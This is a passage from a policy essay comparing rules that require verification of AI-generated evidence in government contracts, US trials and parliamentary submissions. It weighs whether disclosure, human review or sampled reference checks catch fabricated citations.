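These rules bind people who publish with the four organisations, whose editors can send a review back or refuse to publish it. They don't apply to a consultancy that writes a rapid evidence review for a ministry unless the ministry puts them in the contract. Compliance is also hard to measure, because a count of reviews that declare AI use misses those that used it without declaring it. An editor could learn more by requesting the screening records for a random sample of reviews and comparing them with what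 the reviews declared.

### Contracts, trials and parliaments

Newfoundland and Labrador now requires suppliers to disclose their use of AI, a change it made after the false citations in Deloitte's healthcare report. Unlike guidance, a contract lets the government refuse to pay a supplier that doesn't comply. But disclosure alone would not have removed the false citations. Deloitte later admitted to limited AI use, and declaring that on delivery would probably have satisfied a disclosure clause.

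The province could get more from a clause requiring a page number and the supporting passage for every factual claim. If the department also had to check a sample before making the last payment, the supplier would have a reason to open the sources first. Paying someone to do the checking would cost the department far less than the C$1.6 million it paid for the report.

A proposed rule for US federal trials, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would go further in one respect by requiring evidence that the machine's method is reliable. It would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. A judge could admit this evidence only if it met Rule 702's standards for expert testimony: it must help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

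This treats an AI output much like a reading from an instrument that needs calibration. If a manufacturer in a lawsuit over a heater fire offered an AI analysis of the fire's cause, the manufacturer would have to show how well the system performs on fires with known causes. The evidence rule would not apply to the agency's own decision on the heater rule, since rules of evidence govern trials rather than rulemaking.

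The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The proposal is not in force and, under the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 2027. Publishing it does not commit the committee to adopting it. One criticism is that it could make weak machine-generated evidence look reliable by letting parties introduce it without an expert whom the other side can question.

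Parliaments can also receive false AI-generated evidence, since anyone can send them submissions. In 2023, Australian academics used Google's Bard, an AI chatbot, to help prepare a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into consultancy firms. Bard's output included several made-up scandals. One claim concerned KPMG's audit of the Commonwealth Bank, which KPMG had never audited. The firms complained, and the academics apologised. Parliamentary privilege generally protects submissions from defamation suits, so a firm misrepresented in one has to rely on the committee to correct the record.

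The Australian Senate already had a rule from 1988 that fits such cases, though it does not mention AI. Witnesses must not give evidence that they know to be false, or that they do not believe on reasonable grounds to be substantially true. The Senate can treat a breach as contempt. "Reasonable grounds" is a useful standard because it depends on what the witness did to find out. Someone who read a court file has grounds for repeating its contents, but an unchecked chatbot answer seems a poor basis for accusing a company of wrongdoing.

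A parliament that wanted to be stricter could ask submitters to declare AI use. That would help clerks decide which submissions to check first, but it might lead committees to discount letters from people who struggle with written English and use AI for help. Asking everyone to confirm that they have opened the sources they cite would treat submitters equally.

The table compares the rules by the levels of verification introduced at the start.

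| Rule | Level of verification required | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary-and-capricious test | Support, and attention to important contrary evidence | Opposing parties, then a judge | The court can block the decision or send it back |
| Joint statement and RAISE | No fixed level for AI output, but authors must justify the tool and oversee it | Authors, then editors | Editors can refuse to publish |
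| Newfoundland's AI disclosure term | None | The supplier declares its own use | Depends on the contract |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Reliability of the method, not of each citation | The judge, after the parties argue | The court excludes the evidence |
| Australian Senate's rule for witnesses | Reasonable grounds for believing the evidence | The committee, often after a complaint | Correction, or punishment for contempt |

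The arbitrary-and-capricious test is the strictest rule on paper, but it depends on someone having the money and legal standing to sue. The disclosure clause is the least strict and applies to every contract that contains it.

### Whether disclosure and human review are enough

Critics of these rules can point out that a supplier or an official could obey many of them without opening a single source. A consultant whose staff had only corrected a report's grammar could truthfully write, "we used AI in preparing this report, and our staff reviewed all outputs." That review would not reveal that the Marlow and Teague article contains no data on fires. The declaration might even do harm if it led the agency to assume that the consultant had checked the evidence.

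The NEH case shows another weakness in "human review". Fox accepted the answers, and McDonald saw faults but could not correct them. Both would have counted as safeguards under a rule that requires only a person in the process. To be useful, a reviewer needs the source, enough time to read it, and the authority to change the result. Experiments also suggest that people catch more errors when they see the source's own words than when they see an AI explanation.

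Requiring disclosure still has some value because it shows readers where to look and makes concealment itself a breach, which is easier to prove than carelessness. But the rules often treat a declaration as sufficient, when it should prompt readers to start checking.

Supporters of lighter rules reply that full checking would take as long as doing the work by hand, so nobody would gain from using AI. The Behavioural Insights Team's comparison allows a rough test of this claim. Its AI-assisted review took 27.25 fewer hours than the human one and cited 22 studies, so someone could spend up to 74 minutes checking each study without losing the saving. That is usually long enough to find the passage behind a claim and decide whether it supports the claim, although a difficult economics paper could take longer. In another project, the figure could easily be 30 or 120 minutes.

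The reply is stronger for the higher levels of verification, because looking for missing contrary evidence and judging the strength of each study could easily use up 27 hours. An agency might reasonably limit these checks to the few claims its decision depends on. In the heater review, those would be the claim about fires and perhaps the one about cost, but not the paragraph on the history of electric heating.

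The argument that checking takes too much time fails when the list of sources is short. An HHS employee could have looked up all seven articles in an afternoon. The argument also fails when the law requires somebody to do the reading. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,400 grant applications would take one person about 470 hours, or 12 working weeks. ChatGPT was used instead, and nobody did that reading. If an official owes each grantee an individual decision, the time saved by not reading the file is not an efficiency gain.

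Checking a random sample of references takes less work than checking them all and can still reveal fakes. An official who checked 10 of the 67 references in South Africa's draft AI policy at random would have had a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 6 known fakes, and an 89 per cent chance with 20. One fake would have been reason enough to check the rest. Sampling works less well for rare errors. If only one of the 67 references had been false, a sample of 20 would have had a 30 per cent chance of including it, so claims the decision depends on need a full check whatever the sample shows.

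A rule could also require a record that is hard to produce without checking the source. For each important claim, the checker would note the page, copy the supporting sentence, and sign the entry. This would add perhaps a minute for someone who already has the source open. An AI tool could fill in the form, so the agency would have to check some entries against the sources itself. But a quotation that is not on the cited page is easy to spot, and the person who signed the entry would have to explain it.
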